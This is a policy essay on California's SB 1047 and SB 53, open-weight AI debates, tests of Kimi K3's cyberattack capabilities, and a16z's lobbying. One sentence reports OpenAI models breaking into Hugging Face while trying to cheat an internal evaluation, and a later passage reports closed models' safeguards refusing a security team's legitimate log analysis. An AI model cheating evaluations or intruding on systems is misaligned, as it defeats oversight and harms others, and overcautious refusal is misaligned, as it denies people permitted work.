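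The new wording was vague, though. In its August reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) complained that the bill ruled out certainty as the standard but gave no guidance on what would be enough. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made the same complaint six days later. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face hosts open models. Unlike a16z, the three organisations described themselves as strong supporters of effective AI regulation. Legislators then changed the standard to "reasonable care", the term that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) uses in its summary of the passed bill. Courts regularly apply that standard in negligence cases, but they had never applied it to a frontier AI model.

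Midha also warned that founders would "risk jail time". In a letter to a16z and Y Combinator, a startup investor that had made a similar claim, Wiener (2024) replied that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not be a crime. The firm responded that company officers would be swearing to predictions about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable disaster. Such lists would have made the certificates less useful, but would not have turned bad forecasts into perjury. The final text dropped the perjury clause, as CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows.

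### The shutdown duty

A duty to shut down every copy of a model would have made open releases impossible. Wiener quoted opponents who said the shutdown and testing rules could amount to "a de facto ban on open-source AI development". He replied that the bill had never required a developer to shut down modified copies it no longer controlled.

The May text was less clear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a model on all computers in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. The June amendment replaced "a person" with the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. Critics' worry in the spring was reasonable, and Wiener largely fixed the problem.

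The firm was still making the claim in August. It argued that the duty covered the original model wherever it was, and covered "derivatives" only if the developer controlled them. But under the committee's definitions, an unmodified copy was also a derivative. If a university downloaded the weights, the duty did not cover its copy, because the developer did not control it.

The letter also warned that hackers could exploit a "kill switch". That would be a serious problem if developers had to hide one inside the weights, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can turn it off there.

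### The thresholds and startups

Midha compared the computing used to train a model to the steel used to make a car, from which a buyer can learn little about what the car can do. He was right that computing is a crude measure of danger. Wiener defended it as a filter because no publicly released model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations, and developers had tested the released models for highly hazardous capabilities.

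Midha's prediction that the rule would soon cover many small developers was weaker. He expected better algorithms to let developers match a model trained with 10^26 operations while using far fewer, but that would put more models below the threshold. Cheaper computing would have a similar effect. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and prices halve, a developer can use twice as many before reaching the cost limit. The bill would cover more models mainly because leading developers spend more each year.

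Midha also asked whether training costs included data and researchers' salaries. The June text included only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices, but was less clear about whether failed or earlier training runs counted.

In its August letter, a16z counted at least three existing models above a threshold of 3×10^25 operations: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1. The bill set that threshold for fine-tuning a model it already covered. The three models' developers had used that much computing for the original training, so the fine-tuning rule did not apply to them.

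The firm also cited export controls from the 1990s that limited sales of "supercomputers" and would now cover smartphones. Those controls were based on computing speed, whereas SB 1047's threshold was based on the total number of calculations used in training, set at 10^26. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that a16z gave for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform that many.

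The firm had a better point when it argued that the bill could affect startups. Several companies it had backed had raised well over $100 million, partly to train models, so Wiener was too confident when he wrote that the bill would affect "only large labs, not startups". But raising $100 million is very different from spending it on computing for one model. Mozilla and the others shared the firm's concern that a new state agency could change the computing threshold from 2027 with little guidance, though the agency could not have lowered the $100 million limit.

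### Other people's modifications

Midha compared the bill to making a car manufacturer pay for every accident in a car that its driver had modified. This was the best founded of the four complaints, though he exaggerated it. The original developer did remain responsible for guarding against critical harms from modified versions, up to a limit. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the final text set that limit at $10 million spent on fine-tuning. A project like Alpaca would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

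However, the bill required developers to take precautions against catastrophe, not every misuse. Carmakers also have to meet safety standards before they sell a car. According to the committee, the state could seek penalties only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation ($10 million for a model that cost $100 million) and 30% for later ones.

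In August the firm made nearly the opposite complaint, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the committee's text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold, so a startup making small changes to an open model was not a developer.

Wiener argued that injured people could already sue developers under ordinary negligence law. The firm answered that contracts between developers and users often block such claims, and cited a California case on "pure economic loss". These defenses help a developer whose software costs a customer money, but they would not help much against the families of people killed in an attack, who had signed no contract.

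Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared the developer of an open model to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They wanted the law to divide responsibility according to what each party could do, and doubted that a developer could identify tests good enough to cover everyone else's modifications.

For most open models, this duty would probably have been manageable. If a model could not help anyone cause mass casualties even after fine-tuning, its developer could have tested it, recorded the results and published the weights. But if cheap fine-tuning could give the model that ability, the developer might have had no lawful way to release the weights. The bill would have restricted some open releases, though only of very large and dangerous models. That was a large part of why its supporters wanted it, whereas Andreessen wanted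 no barriers at all.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles a16z's preference for regulating uses, but the first conflicts with the firm's complaint that the bill would cover too many models.

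A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 regulates how companies develop models, which a16z's roadmap would leave to Congress.

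## Safety advocates' objections and the firm's replies

SB 1047 would have blocked only the most dangerous open releases. Safety advocates think open models are approaching that level of danger. Andreessen Horowitz replies that the evidence is weak and that restrictions would leave AI to a few large companies. Some critics add that the firm's investments explain its position.

### Releases that nobody can take back

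Safety advocates' main worry is that developers cannot recall released weights. The developer of a closed model can add filters on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model gets only the refusals trained into it and can remove them by fine-tuning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted this when it evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even if such a model resists hostile prompts well, people who run it themselves can bypass its safeguards.

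The firm accepts the basic point. In July 2026 it signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Its reply concerns marginal risk, meaning the additional risk that releasing the weights creates. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), the firm's legal chief and a policy colleague, recalled some of the early warnings in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, including one from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had compared releasing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. They answered that a US Commerce Department agency had studied the marginal risk in 2024 and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

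Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out how to assess marginal risk earlier that year, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Researchers should name a specific threat, then work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences work against it, before they try to show how much risk open models add. A model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already write plenty and spam filters catch most of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk for most threats.

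That was a reasonable objection to restrictions in 2024, but it was about missing evidence and much weaker models. The method can also miss a large increase in total danger if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

### What the 2026 tests found

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute produced better evidence in July 2026, when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the first results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

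One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for such work a month earlier, reached step 11, and the best American closed models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best closed models did in about 20 cases.

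On these figures, the best closed models could do everything K3 could do, and do it better. But the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal who cannot get a closed model without safeguards would compare K3 with GLM-5.2, and K3 was clearly better. An attacker can also try again after failing. If the success rate of one in ten is right and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

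The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. Quartz (2026) put K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so criminals would have to rent or steal suitable machines, though plenty are for rent. The security company Irregular ran its own copy, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

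CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. That result does not measure the biological risk, because making a weapon takes much more than getting answers to such questions.

Developers may be able to reduce that risk by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated subjects.

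The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. They were also much smaller than K3. Filtering probably suits facts better than skills, since a model that can repair security holes has to understand them. Still, the experiment gives regulators an option between banning open releases and ignoring them, which is to test whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning.

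### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, and officials in Washington were soon discussing how to keep American companies away from Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that they considered cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence.

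On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

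Even if Kratsios was right, the episode is weak evidence that American openness helps China, because Fable is a closed model.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter two days later. The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Y Combinator. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline to sign.

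Much of the letter resembles Bornstein's business case. The signatories argued that open weights create competition among chip, cloud and application companies as well as model developers, and let customers keep what they build. On safety, they warned that a few dominant closed models would be "single points of failure", and argued that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open ones. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for no "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful extraction from closed models. They never mentioned China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

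Ben Horowitz joined the argument on 26 July in a podcast interview, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). According to the firm's summary, he considers open source critical for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate AI.

Ramaswamy and Perault had addressed China more directly in April. They wrote that 80% of developers building with open-source tools used Chinese ones, and that whoever supplies the models others build on can influence the industry's "incentives and norms". They wanted the government to avoid bans and to make American open models more attractive through purchasing, research money and shared computing.

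They probably overstate the supplier's influence. Thomson Reuters, the news and information company, uses Alibaba's Qwen model and says it "substantially retrained" it to meet its own standards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Because users can modify open models, a news agency can remove political bias, just as a criminal can remove safeguards. Many companies won't bother, though, and some biases will be hard to find.

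### Anthropic's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July. He opposed banning Chinese open models, saying a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most feared an authoritarian government having the world's most powerful AI. Such a government could train its model in secret, so he thought it hardly mattered whether Chinese companies published theirs.

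Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about access and competition, but disagreed that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years.

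The two sides were therefore closer than the fuss over Anthropic's missing signature suggested, and neither wanted a ban. They differed most over mandatory testing, and even a neutral test would affect open models more. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters or restrict who uses it, but if an open model fails and its developer can't make the fix survive fine-tuning, the only safe course may be to keep the weights private.

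Amodei also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thought agreement was possible on biological weapons, since China has as much to fear from them as the United States does. The firm's best argument against the United States testing alone is that it would hold back American open models while Chinese companies like Moonshot kept releasing theirs.

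### When closed models refused to help

An attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face gave both sides an example that July. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI had confirmed its own models broke in while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation.

Hugging Face's security team had to analyze large volumes of logs containing real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quoted the team's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, and none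 of the stolen passwords or other attack data left the company.

In this case, an open model helped a defender when closed ones would not, as the signatories had argued. But GLM-5.2 was useful partly because its safeguards were permissive, and CAISI had found that they also allowed help with developing attacks, so a criminal could use the model too. Closed developers could fix much of the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted service. The incident shows that overcautious safeguards can hinder defenders and that a company under attack may not have time to apply for an exception, but a single case can't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

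### American policy in late 2026

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. On 20 November, AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

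Two Republican committee chairmen in Congress had written to companies that use Chinese models, including the maker of Cursor, so a disclosure rule would probably affect at least one company that Bornstein backed.

The administration acted more firmly on chips. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that it restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers in November. This fits Khawam's view in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they are published.

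So Americans could still publish open weights and use Chinese ones, much as the firm wanted. The year's harshest intervention against particular models had affected closed ones. Forlini reported that in June the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market temporarily, citing security concerns.

### The firm's money

The firm's critics also point to its political spending. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed its launch in August 2025. The network supports light regulation and a single federal AI law that would override stricter state laws.

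Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million that month and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Their combined $50 million was about 62% of the $80.8 million listed for the network by Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network gave a higher total of $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, but NOTUS (2026) noted that this included affiliated nonprofits. At least one of those nonprofits does not have to name its donors.

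The network spent about $8.2 million, nearly all of its spending against candidates, opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, although groups favouring AI safety, including one that Anthropic backed, spent $19 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same AI rules, according to Fortune (2026).

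The network did worse in November. Its largest expenditure in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the network's general election money went to safe seats, so a count of its winning candidates would be a poor measure of its influence. The network still had just over $20 million left.

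Andreessen Horowitz also lobbies through others. The 25 launch signatories of the July letter included the American Innovators Network, a startup group that the firm and Y Combinator back, and three companies the firm has invested in: Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Replit. Because of these ties, the signatories were not all independent of one another.

One reply is that the firm also owns stakes in closed developers. In 2024, xAI, which sells access to its Grok models, and Safe Superintelligence, which has not published a model, both named the firm among their investors. It also received shares in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, through the sale of Cursor. Cheap open models could hurt these holdings, so the firm is not simply promoting whatever it owns. But light regulation would help both open and closed companies, which may be why Brockman, whose company mostly sells closed models, helped fund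 the same campaign.

None of this makes the firm's arguments wrong. K3 reached step 17 regardless of who cites the result, and the non-profit EleutherAI signed the same letter as the venture firms. Amodei's opposition to a ban carries particular weight because Anthropic would probably gain from one.

The firm's interest matters more where readers have to rely on its own figures. Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that open Chinese models had reached 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. That number came from a study by the firm and OpenRouter, a company it had invested in. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market. Anthropic's statements deserve the same scrutiny, since it sells closed models and helps to fund the other side's campaigns. The researcher Yoav Artzi (2026) called the whole discussion "extremely opportunistic" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* and suspected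 that the participants kept it shallow to hide inconvenient complications.
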